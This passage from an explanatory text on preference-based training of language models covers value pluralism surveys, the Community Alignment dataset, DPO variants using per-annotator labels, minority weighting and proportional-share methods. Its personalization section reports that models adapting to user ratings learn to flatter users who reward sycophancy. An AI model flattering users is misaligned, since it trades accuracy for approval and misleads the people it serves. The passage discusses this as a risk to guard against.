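For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday prompts, participants chose between responses written to express different values, including religious values, secular values, security and self-expression. Choices varied widely within every country. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same prompts. The English answers nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and their range covered the preferences of only 41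 percent of participants.

Sampling several answers from a model didn't solve the problem. A set of four included a response with traditional values only 15 percent of the time. When the researchers asked for four responses that "represent diverse values," the figure rose to 60 percent. They then tested whether models could learn each set of values from data built in the two ways. With ordinary samples, the trained models expressed the chosen values hardly more than the original models did. With deliberately varied samples, the fine-tuned models won roughly 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. (One model assigned the labels and judged the results, so these win rates say little about how real users would react.)

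Zhang and colleagues used such varied responses to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see how opinion divides on a single prompt. The median participant completed 26 conversations, which helps developers check whether a preference is stable.

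The 10,000 invented pairs have this problem in a milder form. Every pair offers an uncertain reply and a confident one, so nobody can show a preference for a third kind, such as a confident answer followed by one sentence on what might change it. Many people who dislike admissions of uncertainty might be content with that kind of answer.

### What two labels from one person can reveal

A developer who knows which votes came from the same person can tell apart the two invented populations that both gave A 70 percent of the vote. Suppose everyone judges two similar pairs. In the first population, where everyone has the same mild preference, 49 percent of people choose A both times. In the second, which has a committed minority, 62 percent do.

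Shirali and colleagues improve DPO by using pairs of labels from the same person to estimate how much preferences vary, then adjusting the loss accordingly. The adjustment is approximate, but to make it, the developer only needs to keep an anonymous identifier for each annotator.

With labels from every type of user on every pair, they can recover the best average policy exactly, using a loss that includes only the pairs on which all types agree. If the types choose independently, the odds that all pick A rather than all pick B are the product of each type's own odds. That product depends on the sum of their preferences, and therefore on the average. They prove that with more than three types, no loss of this direct kind can use the remaining pairs and still recover the best average policy. Discarding every disagreement wastes data, so they suggest training a separate reward model for each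 type, averaging the scores, and using the average to relabel the data.

In a test with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short or medium texts, the agreement-based loss raised a reward model's match with the true average from 89.6 to 93.9 percent, and DPO's from 67.4 to 71.7 percent. Real users don't fall into three known types, so these gains are probably near the upper end of what a developer could expect.

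### Giving some people more weight

A developer who knows which users belong to a minority can give their labels more weight. With only two possible replies, this mostly changes which group loses. If each label from the 30 percent counts double, A still has 54 percent of the weighted total, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the trained model gives A about five times as often as B. If each counts triple, the model gives B about 12 times as often as A, so the majority seldom gets the reply it prefers. Weighting helps more when both groups would accept a third reply.

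Some developers would rather maximize the satisfaction of the worst-off group. Shirali and colleagues show that comparisons alone can't support this goal. Comparisons show how much a group prefers one reply to another, but adding ten points to all of that group's scores would leave every comparison unchanged, so which group is worst off depends on an arbitrary starting point. Weighted averages avoid this problem, but someone still has to choose the weights, and Shirali and colleagues call that choice a social and policy question.

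Weights can also guide data collection. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who uses an AI model to predict most people's preferences and can collect real labels for only a fifth of the comparisons. Their method prioritizes comparisons where the prediction is likely to be wrong, with extra weight for people whom the model predicts badly and for a group the developer has chosen to favor. At the strongest setting in their main tests, correcting an error for someone whom the model predicts with an accuracy score of 0.7 counts about 2.5 times as much as correcting an equal error for someone with a score of 0.9.

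Training on the resulting mixture closed 75 to 86 percent of the gap between using only AI guesses and using only true labels. These training tests used synthetic characters, whose preferences may be easier to predict than those of real users.

### Proportional shares

Kim and colleagues propose that the probability that a model gives a response should be at least some fraction of the share of people who like that response best. They also want to limit how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. The simplest rule that achieves both is to pick a random person and give their favorite response, but ordinary comparison data don't contain enough information to apply it.

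Two populations can have the same average preference in every pairwise comparison but different favorites. For example, in one population, half the people rank summary lengths as short, medium, long, and the other half rank them in reverse. In another, half rank them as medium, short, long, and the other half as long, short, medium. Every comparison between two lengths is a 50–50 tie in both populations, but people's favorites are short and long in the first and medium and long in the second.

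The method by Kim and colleagues works out what share of people could favor each response, given the comparisons, and chooses a policy that stays reasonably close to those shares. If the developer can ask people to pick their favorite from all the responses, their answers are a better source for the shares. The guarantee covers only first choices, so a response favored by 30 percent of people could make up 30 percent of replies even if the other 70 percent can't stand it and everyone would have accepted a compromise.

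### Different replies for different users

Personalization can give all of the invented users the wording they want, compared with 70 percent under the best single choice and 58 percent under random matching. A setting or a sentence from the user is enough to identify the preferred wording, and the developer doesn't have to decide whose preference counts more.

The same mechanism can produce flattery. Participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic responses higher, and a model that adapts to each user's ratings would learn to flatter the users who rate flattery highly. Personalization should therefore change an answer's form, such as its length or tone, but not its facts. Shirali and colleagues likewise say that one policy for everyone may be better when truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

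Personalization can also turn into stereotyping if the model guesses a preference from a user's country, age or name. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, even a country chosen at random shifted the models' forecasts. Similarly, group-based methods such as the one tested on coffee drinkers treat everyone with the same recorded traits alike. Users should be able to see and change what the model assumes about them.

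### Preferences that a model should not serve

Some apparent minority preferences are only noise, because people don't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice. Giving that noise a proportional share of the model's replies would make them less predictable without pleasing anyone.

Other minority preferences are real but harmful. A few people in the PRISM conversations probably liked toxic responses very much, and a proportional method would reserve some replies for them. The same problem arises if 30 percent of users prefer an incorrect drug dose. A developer has to exclude such responses by a stated norm before counting anyone's preferences, and should publish the norm, because developers can also label preferences "harmful" when they merely dislike them.

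Asking members of a minority to label what they consider harmful can hurt them. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend that members of targeted communities help label hateful posts, but warn that reading slurs and threats is psychologically harmful. They ask for fair pay, voluntary participation, clear warnings and mental health support, and caution against treating a few annotators as representative of a whole community.

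In the invented example, the preference for confident wording is real and harmless as long as the answer is right. When the answer is uncertain, a developer who values honesty can't fully satisfy that preference, but can have the model state the uncertainty in only a few words for users who ask for plain answers. Users who never ask will get the default, so the developer should tell them that they can ask.
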